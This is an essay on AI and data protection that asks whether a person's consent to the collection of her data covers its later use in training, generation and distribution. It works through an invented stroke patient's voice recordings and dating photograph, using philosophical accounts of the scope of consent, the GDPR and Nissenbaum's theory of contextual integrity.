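# Does Consent Carry Over? Personal Data in AI from Collection to Training, Generation and Distribution

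## What are the four stages, and what is consent supposed to do at each?

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, as when a patient agrees to an operation. In data protection law, consent is also one of several grounds on which an organisation may use personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a face, a medical file or a voice recording. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need large amounts of this data and often use it more than once. A recording made for one purpose can help to build a model, the model can produce new recordings, and people can distribute those recordings anywhere.

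Four stages cover most of what happens to personal data in AI. Collection is obtaining the data, from the person or from a source such as the web. Training is using the data to build or adjust a model. Generation is running the model to produce new text, images or sound. Distribution is passing on the original data, the model, or what the model produced. The EU taskforce that examined ChatGPT used five stages, which GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* lists as collection, pre-processing, training, prompts and output, and further training on the prompts. The exact division matters less than the taskforce's rule that each processing of personal data needs a legal ground. One consent can supply the ground for several operations if they serve the same purpose, but the purpose often changes between stages, and so do the people in charge.

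### One voice, four stages

In an invented case, a hospital asks Marta, who has had a stroke, to read two hundred sentences aloud for a study of how speech recovers. She signs a form that describes the study.

At collection, the researchers record Marta's voice. Anyone who listens to the files can hear her slurring as well as her words. The familiar risk is that a stranger hears the recordings, or a thief copies them, and learns who she is and that she has been ill. Because the hospital decides why and how to record her, it is the "controller" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), or GDPR.

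Two years later an engineering team uses Marta's recordings and those of several thousand other speakers to train a text-to-speech model, which turns written sentences into audio. The team may belong to the hospital or to a company. A company that only follows the hospital's detailed instructions is a "processor", and the hospital remains the controller. A company that chooses for itself which data to use, and for what purpose, becomes a controller in its own right. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a chapter of an EU training handbook, applies the same distinction to a toy maker that commissions a diagnostic model from a hospital. Either way, people Marta has never met may now be working with her voice. The new risk is that something of her recordings persists in the model even after the files are deleted.

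At the generation stage, a user types a sentence and the model speaks it in Marta's voice. The user might be a therapist at the hospital or a customer of a firm that licensed the model. The model can make her seem to say anything, whereas a stolen recording contains only what she read aloud. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a voice actor who agrees to the use of recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on them could also imitate the actor delivering hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

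Finally, the company posts some clips as a demonstration and puts the model online for anyone to download. Each clip contains one utterance, but anyone can hear it, and some listeners will take it for the real Marta. Strangers can use the model to make more clips. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered such releases in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, which is a consultation text, not final guidance. Where a model or dataset includes personal data, the ICO treats publishing it as a separate processing activity, which must be fair, lawful and transparent. The ICO points out that open release is irreversible and that later users may remove the security measures. It wants developers to erase or anonymise the personal data first or, failing that, to limit access to the model, for instance by offering it only through an interface.

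### How a recording becomes part of a model

A model of this kind is a very large formula. Its adjustable numbers, the parameters, start at more or less arbitrary values, and at that point the model turns any sentence into noise. Training consists of one short routine, repeated. The training program gives the model a sentence that Marta read, with a label for the speaker, and the model produces some audio. The program measures how far that audio lies from her actual recording; this distance is the loss, L. It then works out for every parameter whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would reduce the loss, and shifts each one a little in that direction. In symbols:

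θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. Training then repeats the step with the next sentence and the next speaker.

After many training steps, the model can read out sentences that nobody in the dataset ever spoke. Marta's two hundred sentences changed a huge number of parameters by tiny amounts, as did everyone else's, so no single parameter is hers. The parameters mostly capture general patterns, such as how vowels run into consonants and how one voice differs from another. The engineers can delete every audio file and the model will work as before. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that if Marta withdraws her consent, a trace of her data stays in the parameters, and nobody can cleanly remove it without retraining the model.

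Besides learning patterns, a model sometimes memorises particular training data, storing it in a form that someone can extract. The training routine above lowers the loss by whatever means works. For a passage that occurs many times in the dataset, or that resembles nothing else in it, that may mean reproducing the passage outright. Suppose Marta gave her name and address at the start of a session, and someone copied that file into the dataset several times. The right prompt might then bring the passage back almost word for word. Imitation is a different danger. A model can speak new sentences in her voice without being able to reproduce any recording of her, while a model that only transcribes speech cannot imitate her but might still leak her address. The ICO lists leaks of training data among the risks to organisations that adopt someone else's model. Whether the model itself counts as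 personal data is a separate legal question.

### What consent changes

Dougherty (2021) writes in *Consent* that permissive consent "releases people from duties". Before Marta agrees, the hospital has a duty not to record her for its study. Once she agrees, that duty lapses, even though the act of recording is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to them under a certain description of that act. Marta agreed to recordings described as part of a study of speech recovery. Pistilli and Trevelin add that consent can also create duties. If the hospital promised to keep the files within the study, it took on a duty to do so.

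The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews seven rationales for requiring consent, mainly with medical intervention in mind, and they apply unevenly to data. Protecting a patient's health explains much of why surgery requires consent, but it explains little about training, which never physically touches Marta. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about experiments on stored tissue. Non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, fits better. It may explain why research participants can leave a study at any point, and a company that can make Marta's voice say whatever it likes has considerable control of this kind over her. The rationale of personal integrity might also apply. On one version of it, interference becomes gradually less serious the further it is from the body, but still matters beyond the skin. A copied voice is plausibly closer to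 the body than a row in a spreadsheet is.

In medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, is informed, and chooses voluntarily. Capacity is a concern here because a stroke can impair a person's understanding of language. If a patient lacks capacity, the decision rests on an advance directive or a proxy. Philosophers disagree about whether being informed requires the participant to understand the explanation or only to receive a good one. This matters because many people in clinical trials overestimate how much the trial will help them. As for voluntariness, a patient may wonder how free she is to refuse when the people asking are also treating her.

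The GDPR sets similar legal conditions and adds others. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains each term in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). "Specific" means a separate opt-in for each purpose. In one of the Board's examples, a hospital telephones patients and records their agreement to the use of their dental records in a research programme called project X. Their consent covers only that project. "Informed" means that the person knows at least who the controller is, what data it will use and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. Any other controller relying on the same consent must be named, so a speech company not named on Marta's form cannot rely on her signature.

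Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The Board faults a festival that collects consent to marketing with one click online but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. Uses of the data before withdrawal stay lawful, but the controller must then stop using the data, and must delete them unless another legal ground justifies keeping them.

A hospital can meet all this at collection with a decent form and an unhurried conversation with the patient. Training is harder. The *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* chapter mentions that a developer might have to find and ask a very large number of people, and would struggle to tell them anything specific about a process that even experts only partly understand. For generation, Pistilli and Trevelin go further, arguing that people cannot meaningfully consent to outputs at all because nobody can foresee them. Taken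 literally, that standard is too strict, since consent in medicine has never required knowledge of every fact, and a patient who agrees to an operation does not foresee every cut. Their argument is stronger when applied to kinds of use. Marta could understand "the model will read exercises to other patients" or "anyone may make the model say anything", but the hospital told her neither. After distribution, the weak point is withdrawal. Marta can still withdraw and the hospital can still stop, but the copies on other people's computers remain.

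### Lawful use without consent

A use of personal data can be lawful without consent. Article 6 of the EU regulation lists six legal bases: the person's consent; necessity for a contract with that person; a legal obligation; the protection of someone's vital interests; a task in the public interest or under official authority; and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or rights override them. Public authorities may not rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. "Necessary" has a narrow meaning in data protection law, so in practice, according to the *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* chapter, developers who train at scale must usually choose between consent and legitimate interests. The choice is narrower still for Marta's recordings, because health data fall under additional rules that contain no general exception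 for legitimate interests.

Developers may soon have a clearer legal basis for using personal data in AI. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position includes an article that would expressly allow AI to be developed and operated on the basis of legitimate interest. Many providers already rely on that basis, though its legality has been in dispute. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position also adds safeguards for using sensitive data in training. These amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

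However, under the *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, a controller that asked for consent cannot switch to legitimate interest afterwards if the consent proves faulty. Where legitimate interest does apply, it makes the use lawful but does not show that Marta agreed to it. Showing that the use is also fair to her requires a separate argument.

### When the stages come apart

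Marta's recordings passed through the stages in order, but a recording can skip the training stage. Some speech models can imitate a person who appears nowhere in their training data. They learn from thousands of other speakers how voices vary. When used, they take a short recording of a new person as input, along with the text, and speak the text in a matching voice. Microsoft's VALL-E, a research system from 2023, needed three seconds of audio, so a voicemail greeting would be enough. Because this does not change the model's parameters, Marta's refusal to let anyone train on her voice would not protect her.

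The gap can occur elsewhere too. A hospital might use her recordings to train a model that transcribes speech but doesn't generate it, or publish the recordings without training a model. The sequence can also repeat. Once synthetic clips of her are online, another developer may collect them as training data, with a different name attached or none.

Marta consented once, when her data was collected, to one description of what would happen to it. When does consent given at one stage cover what other people do with the data at another, and if it doesn't, what could justify their use of it?

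## What decides how far a consent reaches?

Suppose Marta signed no form. A researcher at the hospital asked whether he could record her for a study of how speech recovers after a stroke, and she answered, "You may record my voice." He clearly may record her. Whether an engineer may later train a model on the file depends on the scope of her consent, meaning the set of actions it makes permissible.

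Philosophers have offered three accounts of what determines the scope of consent: the intention of the person who consents, what she and the other party communicate to each other, and the evidence available to the other party. Tom Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) compares these accounts and defends the third. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* introduces the problem by asking whether a friend who is allowed to stay in someone's holiday home may also bring a partner or a dog.

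### What Marta intended

On the mental account, consent is a state of mind, and it covers an act if the person intends to release someone from the duty not to do that act. This view is appealing because consent gives people control over what others may do to them, and they have the most control if their own decision is enough. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that a promise must reach its recipient but deny that consent must.

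Marta was thinking of researchers who would listen to her speech and measure it, not of a model that talks, so training, imitation and online clips all seem to fall outside her consent. But the account can also make her consent broader than what she told anyone. If she had privately decided that the hospital could do whatever it liked with the recordings, training on them would be permissible. An engineer who trained on them without knowing this would be reckless, but he would have her consent.

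Dougherty's objection concerns mistakes and private reservations. In Woodard's version, the owner of the holiday home tells her friend to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden retriever but is actually a Labrador. Intuitively, he may still bring it, even if she was privately determined to keep Labradors out, because what she told him outweighs what she had in mind.

People often consent without knowing every detail of what will be done. Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, an essay with the same title as Dougherty's book, imagines a patient who lets a clinician take blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She cannot have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe. If consent covered only what people intend in every detail, nobody could ever permit anything. Manson's solution is to count only the details that would make the act a wrong if she had not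 consented. The patient needs to know about the piercing of her skin and intend to allow it, but she doesn't need to know where the syringe comes from, because using Scottish goods would not wrong her.

An engineer could say that training resembles the syringe, because Marta let the hospital analyse her recordings and training is one more way of analysing them. Marta could answer that training is a further use of her voice, which nobody may make without asking her. Her intentions alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what claims she had in the first place.

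### What the two of them understood

Other philosophers think that consent requires successful communication. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) give the example of Vincent, a patient who agrees to let a doctor put "a needle" into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the kind used for drawing blood, but the doctor uses a much larger one. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he permitted the large one, even if it surprised him. If he took it to mean an ordinary hypodermic while the doctor meant any medical needle, he permitted only the hypodermic. If the doctor meant specifically the large needle and Vincent thought he meant the small one, communication failed and Vincent permitted nothing.

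By the same analysis, how far Marta's consent reaches depends on what she and the researcher both understood "record" to mean. If both took it to mean recording for research at the hospital, her consent covers a later hospital study of stroke and speech, even though she never imagined that study. If he meant any research and she understood only the recovery study, her consent covers only the recovery study. If a company instead stages a "speech study" purely to obtain training material, and the volunteers think they are helping with research, they and the company have no use in common, so even the recording lacks consent. Nobody mentioned a synthetic voice or an online demonstration in any of these cases, and Marta's consent covers neither.

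Millum and Bromwich also distinguish a risk that nobody knows about from one that the doctor knows and hides. Consent to an experimental drug is valid despite unknown risks. But a doctor who withholds a known risk, with reason to think it would matter to the patient, gains illegitimate control over the decision, which makes the consent invalid. So if the hospital had already agreed to supply recordings to a speech company and didn't tell Marta, even her consent to the recording is doubtful. If the idea of training came up two years later, her consent to the recording stands but doesn't extend to training.

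### What the evidence supports

Dougherty thinks that consent requires some deliberate behaviour, such as giving permission or making a request, but that the other party need not have understood it. The scope of the consent then depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, states the principle in full. An act falls within a person's consent at a given time if she has consented and not withdrawn her consent, and if reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant it to cover that act. This must hold both for the evidence available to the other party and for the evidence he would have after making the enquiries he ought to make. Evidence includes conventions, the setting and his knowledge of her, and he needs more of it when the stakes are higher. The principle rests on the idea that consent is something a person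 can cite to justify his conduct to the one who gave it.

The researcher can easily justify playing the file to a colleague on the study. An engineer who finds it two years later has a note saying that a stroke patient agreed to a recording for research on recovery. That is poor evidence that the patient, Marta, meant to allow a speaking model, and with so much at stake he ought to ask her. Her reply would be a fresh consent or a refusal, so in practice the principle mostly requires a new decision from her. He can't appeal to changed customs either, because a custom that arose after Marta agreed is weak evidence of what she meant. If people come to expect that any recording may train a model, the words "you may record my voice" may permit more from someone who says them then.

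Ichikawa mainly objects that Dougherty treats a duty to check as part of the consent itself. Suppose Marta had added "and use it for anything you like", but a passing trolley drowned out the words. On Dougherty's principle, her consent covers training only once better evidence turns up, even though she has done nothing more in the meantime. Ichikawa would say that she consented all along, and that a hospital that trained a model without checking would treat her carelessly, which is a lesser wrong than using her voice without consent.

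He also finds the principle too demanding. Where xenophobia is common, a surgeon with a foreign degree would need evidence that each patient accepts foreign-trained surgeons, or the operation would be an assault. A developer with several thousand speakers would need similar evidence for every use to which some of them might object. The requirement is less absurd for voice copying than for surgery, since reluctance to have one's voice copied is not a prejudice and a developer should expect it. It is harder to answer Woodard's complaint that the two sides will often disagree about what the evidence supports, and that the principle is little help in settling the disagreement.

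The accounts mostly agree about Marta's bare sentence, though. Unless she privately intended something unusual, none of them allows anyone to make her voice say new things or put clips online. They disagree about silent reservations and misheard words. An engineer who never met her can rely only on the record, whichever account is true.

### Waiving one claim and keeping the rest

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill start from the obligations people already have to one another. Surgery needs consent because people are obliged not to cut each other, and the patient waives that obligation for a particular operation. Manson stresses in his essay that the patient keeps the right itself and only makes an exception to it. Heart surgery involves weightier obligations than taking a pulse, so it calls for a stricter standard of consent. Manson and O'Neill deny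 that more specific consent is always ethically better.

Manson and O'Neill think that what someone does with information, such as acquiring, using or disclosing it, matters more than whether it is private, medical or genetic, according to Lerner's review, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008). Marta presumably has a claim against people recording her without permission, a claim that the hospital keep her illness confidential, and a claim against anyone passing off invented speech as hers. Saying "You may record my voice" waives only the first claim.

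Training is a harder case. If adjusting a model's parameters with Marta's recordings does her no wrong, it needs no waiver, and it doesn't matter that she never mentioned it. But if she has a claim against it, she has not waived that claim. We cannot use the waiver account to tell which is true, because it takes people's claims as its starting point, and people still disagree about what claims anyone has against AI training. Lerner, reviewing the book, criticises it for containing almost no case studies, and one about the reuse of data would have helped here.

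### Consequences and descriptions

O'Neill (2001) explains in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent is narrow because, like belief or hope, it is an attitude to something under a particular description. A person can hope to meet the new mayor without hoping to meet the worst driver in town, even if they are the same man. So consenting to a proposal does not automatically mean consenting to its logical implications, its consequences or a more specific description of it. In O'Neill's example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would imply has not consented to receiving the bad news.

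Applied strictly, this would raise the puzzle of the Scottish syringe again. Manson avoids it by distinguishing agreement from permission. The patient permitted the use of a Scottish syringe but never agreed to it, because nobody can agree to something without knowing of it. Marta likewise permits a recording on whatever make of microphone the researcher owns. But if he is also gathering material for a commercial voice clone when he records her, that further description of his act concerns a possible wrong to her, and her agreement to "recording" does not cover it.

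Consent to an act does not automatically cover its consequences. Manson describes a woman who has casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks, believing that they have begun a relationship. Her consent to the sex remains valid, even though she would have refused had she known, but it did not permit the pestering. Similarly, if a thief stole the hospital's files, Marta's consent to the recording would still stand, but it would not excuse the thief. Training a model and publishing its output are also later acts that somebody chooses, unlike a bruise from a needle. Her consent does not cover them merely because they could not have happened without it.

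### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI creates a "consent gap", in which people can agree to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to the many outputs that it later makes possible. They trace the gap to a scope problem, a temporality problem and an "autonomy trap".

Part of the scope problem is that people don't know about the use. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them. That is a serious complaint, but those people gave no consent whose scope could be disputed. Scope is harder to decide when a person knows about the training and agrees to it but cannot foresee what the model will produce.

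Consent often involves this kind of ignorance. Manson points out that someone who lends a friend a camera doesn't know which pictures the friend will take. A customer who asks for five red apples leaves open which five, but hasn't asked for green ones. Manson calls such consent "open-but-bounded". In Pistilli and Trevelin's own example, an actor's consent to audiobook narration clearly excluded hate speech in his voice, but nothing prevented the model from producing it.

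They are more convincing about inferences. The retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant, and a father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after she began to receive advertisements for baby goods. A shopper who lets a shop log her purchases may have no idea that she is also revealing her health, which is a different kind of information from the purchases she expected it to record.

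The temporality problem arises partly because data leave a trace in a model's parameters. Developers also keep retraining and adapting models, and one model's outputs can become training data for the next. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that withdrawal may lose its meaning and that the original consent decays. But permanence alone does not invalidate consent, since people can validly consent to a tattoo. Consent is invalid when it rests on a false promise that data can be withdrawn, as when a hospital assures people that they can take their data out of a model but has no way to remove it.

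"Decay" is also a misleading word for what happens over time. Manson imagines a man who asks "May I kiss you?", hears yes, leaves, and comes back twenty years later for the kiss. The yes only ever covered a kiss at about that moment, so it did not weaken over those years. If three firms in turn adapt a model trained on Marta's voice, the last version may well fall outside what she agreed to, even within a week, because other people are doing other things with it.

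The autonomy trap is that consent, which is meant to express self-determination, can later reduce it. A person agrees to share financial data, and a lender refuses her a loan based on a score from an algorithm trained on such data. Or she agrees to training, and a synthetic version of her is made to say things she would never say. But people often limit their future choices autonomously, for example by marrying or taking out a mortgage. In the lending example, refusing consent to training might not have helped her, because an algorithm can score people whose data wasn't used to train it. The synthetic version is a better example because it requires data from her in particular. How much control she loses depends on who may use the synthetic version, for what, and whether she can stop them.

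At the end of their chapter, Pistilli and Trevelin turn to the waiver account, drawing on Catherine Flick's work on consent in information technology. This changes the nature of the gap, because if consent waives only particular claims, an output that goes beyond the waiver and infringes another claim is unpermitted, and whoever makes it needs some other justification.

### Agreeing to uses that nobody can list

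The best reply to Pistilli and Trevelin is that people can validly agree to open-ended uses when they know the uses are open-ended. Someone who releases a portrait to the press for any editorial use doesn't know which newspapers will print it or beside which stories, but she is aware of this and understands what newspapers generally do with portraits. If Marta can give the same kind of permission for her voice, the gap can in principle be closed.

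Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend open-ended consent to medical research. They reject the idea that only specific consent can be valid, which they call the "fallacy of specific consent". People marry without knowing how their lives will turn out, for example, and let a friend order for them in a restaurant. Someone who delegates a choice needs different information from someone who makes it herself, because she needs to know how the other person will choose, with what values and to what end. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports that other defenders of such broad consent argue that forbidding people to give it is paternalistic.

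O'Neill is less confident, because large databases can overwhelm anyone's ability to understand what is at stake, and consent given without that understanding justifies nothing. She suggests that the public might first approve a system for handling data. Individuals would then give a more limited consent within it and have simple ways to check what happens to their data. Sheehan and colleagues similarly want participants to consent to a process of governance, with a body that keeps to the original purpose of the collection. A hospital can set up such a body, but a company that lets anyone download a model leaves later decisions to people Marta cannot know anything about.

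Unforeseeable kinds of use remain a problem even with good governance. A woman who released her portrait in 1995 could expect cropping and unkind captions, but hardly a program that makes the face speak. She might have signed for "any use by any means, known or unknown". On the mental account, that could be enough if she really meant it. Manson's account is stricter. It requires her to know what type of act she is allowing that would otherwise breach her rights, and she cannot know a type that nobody has yet thought of. Sheehan and colleagues admit that nobody foresaw the value of sequencing the whole genome of every sample in a biobank. They reply that researchers can build in ways to contact participants and ask again, which is sensible, but the new kind of use then rests on a new consent.

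Permanence is the other difficulty. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* notes that broad consent can run for up to thirty years in Europe, during which laws and research values may change radically. Sheehan and colleagues let participants withdraw from future research, and the commitments they compare with broad consent, such as taking a flight or marrying, also end or can be ended. A downloaded voice model can go on producing new speech after Marta has changed her mind, whereas a printed portrait stays the same picture even if it lasts forever. She could validly accept even that for known kinds of use, but only if someone first told her that nobody could recall the model.

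## Does contextual integrity give a better test than consent?

The philosophical accounts of consent all start from something Marta intended, said or gave evidence of, whereas contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, starts from the setting in which she disclosed the information. On this theory, privacy is respected when information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, such as medicine, education or friendship. For example, a doctor may tell a liver specialist about a patient's drinking problem but may not tell the patient's employer, and most people know this without asking what the patient signed.

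Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) used the theory to explain how surveillance can wrong people in plain view on a public street. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society has separate spheres, each with its own rules about who should get what. In her version, each setting has norms about what information is appropriate to reveal there and where that information may go next. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she says people care most that information about them flows appropriately. She denies that the right to privacy is a right to control this information or to keep it from others.

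### One photograph at four stages

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of personal information by five parameters: the subject, whom the information is about; the sender; the recipient; the type of information; and the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient. Consent is one of many transmission principles. Information can also pass in confidence, by sale, in exchange for similar information, or under a warrant. When a norm does require consent, it may be a parent's, and it may be only one of several conditions.

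Suppose Marta posts a photograph of herself on a dating site. The site passes its members' photographs to an AI company, as OkCupid once did, and in this invented case the company trains an image generator on them. A user then asks for a picture of Marta and puts the result online.

| | Collection | Training | Generation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta | Marta | Marta |
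| Sender | Marta | The dating site | The AI company | The user |
| Recipient | The site and its members | The AI company | The user | Anyone online |
| Type of information | Her photograph | Her photograph | An invented picture of her | An invented picture of her, which may pass for real |
| Transmission principle | She posts it to meet people | A contract between two companies | The user's request | No restriction |

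By the end, only the data subject is the same. Most of the people who look at Marta's picture on the dating site have posted pictures of themselves, and the AI company has not. The company might argue that training changed nothing, because Marta had already shown the picture to thousands of strangers. Nissenbaum answers a similar defence of video cameras in public places, which is that any passer-by can already see the people being filmed. Those people can see the passers-by too, but they cannot see who is watching through the camera.

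The table would look different if the dating site trained the model itself, because the photograph would stay with the same recipient. All five parameters might then keep their values even though the use had changed completely. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is that a company can obtain data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the two firms could not have shared it. In-house training is at least as good a reason to add use. One could also write the restriction into the transmission principle ("for finding a partner only"), but then someone has to show that this was the norm.

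Contextual integrity fits generation less well. An invented picture of Marta on a beach is hardly information about her, since she was never there, and if the user keeps it to himself, almost nothing has flowed to anyone. Surveys about sexual deepfakes therefore ask about making a picture separately from sharing it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) cites the legal scholar Lisa Austin's point that concepts such as harassment and defamation describe some misuses of information more precisely than contextual norms do. Impersonation seems to be another such concept.

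### How to judge a new flow

In Nissenbaum's procedure, the evaluator first fills in the parameters for the new practice and compares them with the established norms. Members of a dating site expect other members, and perhaps the site's moderators, to see their pictures, but they don't expect an AI company to see them. So transferring the pictures to an AI company breaches a norm, and Nissenbaum would presume that it violates privacy.

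That presumption can be overturned, because some new flows are better than the old ones. The evaluator next compares the old and new flows in three respects: whose interests each serves or harms, how each affects ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and how well each serves the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum illustrates the last with medicine. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same purposes can also count against a patient's wishes. For example, doctors may have to report an infectious disease to public health officials, whether or not the patient agrees, to help contain it.

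If the AI company uses the dating photographs to build a face recognition tool that lets anyone identify a stranger, the company gains, while members risk being traced by people they have rejected. People who attend political protests may also lose their anonymity. Dating depends on people showing themselves as they are, and they will do so less if a stranger can use a profile picture to find out where they live. If the company instead builds a model that detects profiles with stolen photographs, it protects members and makes the site better for dating. A single clause in the terms of service ("we may use your photographs to develop AI") could cover both models. Nissenbaum's procedure distinguishes between them without requiring Marta to foresee either.

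However, contextual integrity does not give her a veto. If she objects to the fraud detector, the evaluator weighs her objection as one interest among others. That may be acceptable for a model that checks pictures for theft, but it is much less so for one that produces new pictures of her. Part of her complaint there is that somebody else decided, and a flow can suit its setting even when it uses something she had the right to refuse.

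### Data that nobody handed over

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that consent has a further weakness, which better forms and clearer notices cannot fix. A notice simple enough to read leaves out details that matter, but including them all makes it confusing even to experts. They call this the transparency paradox. Many valuable uses of data also emerge only later, so a notice given in advance cannot cover them.

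Even a fully informed refusal may achieve little. Target learned which purchases suggest pregnancy by studying the few customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among everyone else. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because when a few people disclose something, they expose everyone who resembles them. The closer the consenting group comes to a representative sample, the less anyone else gains by withholding consent. This is a strong objection to relying on consent when a model makes predictions about people in general, but a weaker one when the model has to imitate Marta in particular, since other people's photographs do not reveal her face.

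Nissenbaum's later article describes such inferences as a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data, such as a pregnancy, from "lower-order" data, such as purchases of vitamins. Nissenbaum rejects companies' common assumption that if they obtained the lower-order data properly, they may treat whatever they infer from it in the same way. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then inferring it from a list of friends breaches the norm, even if the user shared the list freely. She compares such inferences to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by saying that each ingredient is harmless. A dangerous product sometimes justifies tighter rules on its ingredients, as when the US government proposed to register large purchases of ammonium nitrate.

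Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply at the bottom of the data chain, where the data are raw signals. She describes a manufacturer of smart building controls who could not see what privacy had to do with readings from light and motion sensors, although such readings can reveal where people are. People have norms about information they understand, such as a diagnosis or a home address, but raw signals have no such meaning until somebody interprets them. Training raises much the same problem. People have expectations about who may see a photograph, but few have any about adjustments to a model's parameters, and an engineer may not know in advance what the model will be able to infer. Nissenbaum offers principles here instead of a test. One is that those who process the data should have to show that the results do no harm.

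### What people say about reuse for training

Applying the theory requires knowing what the norms are, and researchers often study them with vignettes, short scenarios in which they vary one parameter at a time. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 300 American ChatGPT users rate 30 vignettes each. Every vignette described somebody sharing the participant's conversations with an outside body. The researchers varied the recipient, its location, the purpose (including "training future AI models"), the kind of conversation, whether the participant had been asked or told, and whether the data had been anonymised or stripped of identifying details.

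Changing the purpose from improving users' experience to training future models lowered the average appropriateness rating by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 1.2, so any real effect is probably smaller than three points. Replacing a hospital with a big technology company also had no detectable effect. Ratings fell by 4.2 points when nobody had told the participant about the collection, by 2.0 when identifying details remained, and by 1.4 when the data were not anonymised. These effects are also small, since the ratings had a standard deviation of 31.

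Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters to users and that recipient and purpose do not. Their figures support the weaker claim that being told about the collection matters. Participants who were just informed of it rated it only 0.4 points lower than those who were asked for consent in advance, a difference well within chance. Even with consent, anonymisation and a hospital as the recipient, the estimated rating was only 41, so on average consent did not make the sharing acceptable.

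The finding about context is also doubtful. The same participants were fairly willing, at 63 out of 100, to let chatbots use their chat history in return for more personal answers. That question was worded differently, but the answers suggest that people care where their conversations go and who benefits. They may have objected so strongly to any outside sharing that the identity of the outsider hardly mattered. Nissenbaum cites two earlier vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people were sensitive to all five parameters.

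Recipient and purpose mattered to participants in eight British focus groups on sharing health data for AI research. According to *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, participants generally trusted universities and suspected companies of chasing profit, but would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. They preferred sharing data for a specific purpose to pooling it on a large scale. Focus groups cannot measure how common these views are. Medicine, unlike chatbots, has old and familiar norms about who may know what, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

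### Are there any norms to apply?

Surveys measure preferences, which are not enough to establish a norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make this criticism of research on language models. They examined nine works that used contextual integrity to test whether chatbots and AI agents handle information properly. Seven specified all five parameters, but all nine substituted laws or people's preferences for norms, and none asked whether the norms were legitimate. A law is a poor substitute, they point out, because photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate their privacy. Preferences are a better starting point, though a majority may dislike a practice that serves everyone, such as disease reporting. The nine works mostly concern what a model reveals in use, so we would learn little about training from them even if they had applied the theory in full.

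If there are no settled norms for AI training, the first step of the procedure has nothing to compare the new flow with. Nissenbaum now accepts that many new practices have no sensible precursor, and replies that the evaluator can map the flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes. The verdict then depends entirely on a comparison of values, which Diamantis considers far too open-ended. He imagines a neutral judge who must balance autonomy, efficiency, security, democracy and the pursuit of wealth, with no ranking among them. Such a judge could defend either verdict in almost any case, and Diamantis expects the side with better lawyers to win. On a consent theory, by contrast, a company that never disclosed a practice has clearly done wrong. The dating example shows that purposes can sometimes settle a case, but they would help less with an image generator that makes advertisements,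 because such a generator neither serves dating nor obviously damages it.

Other critics think the theory favours existing practices too much. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms because they tend to reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that they may instead reflect what suited the powerful, and hopes that evaluating them will expose this. Diamantis worries that a company could loosen its practices gradually without ever departing noticeably from what people expected, because each new practice would become the standard for judging the next. A mistaken ruling in the company's favour would also tend to last, since people would get used to what the court allowed, whereas a company that lost could alter the practice slightly and try again.

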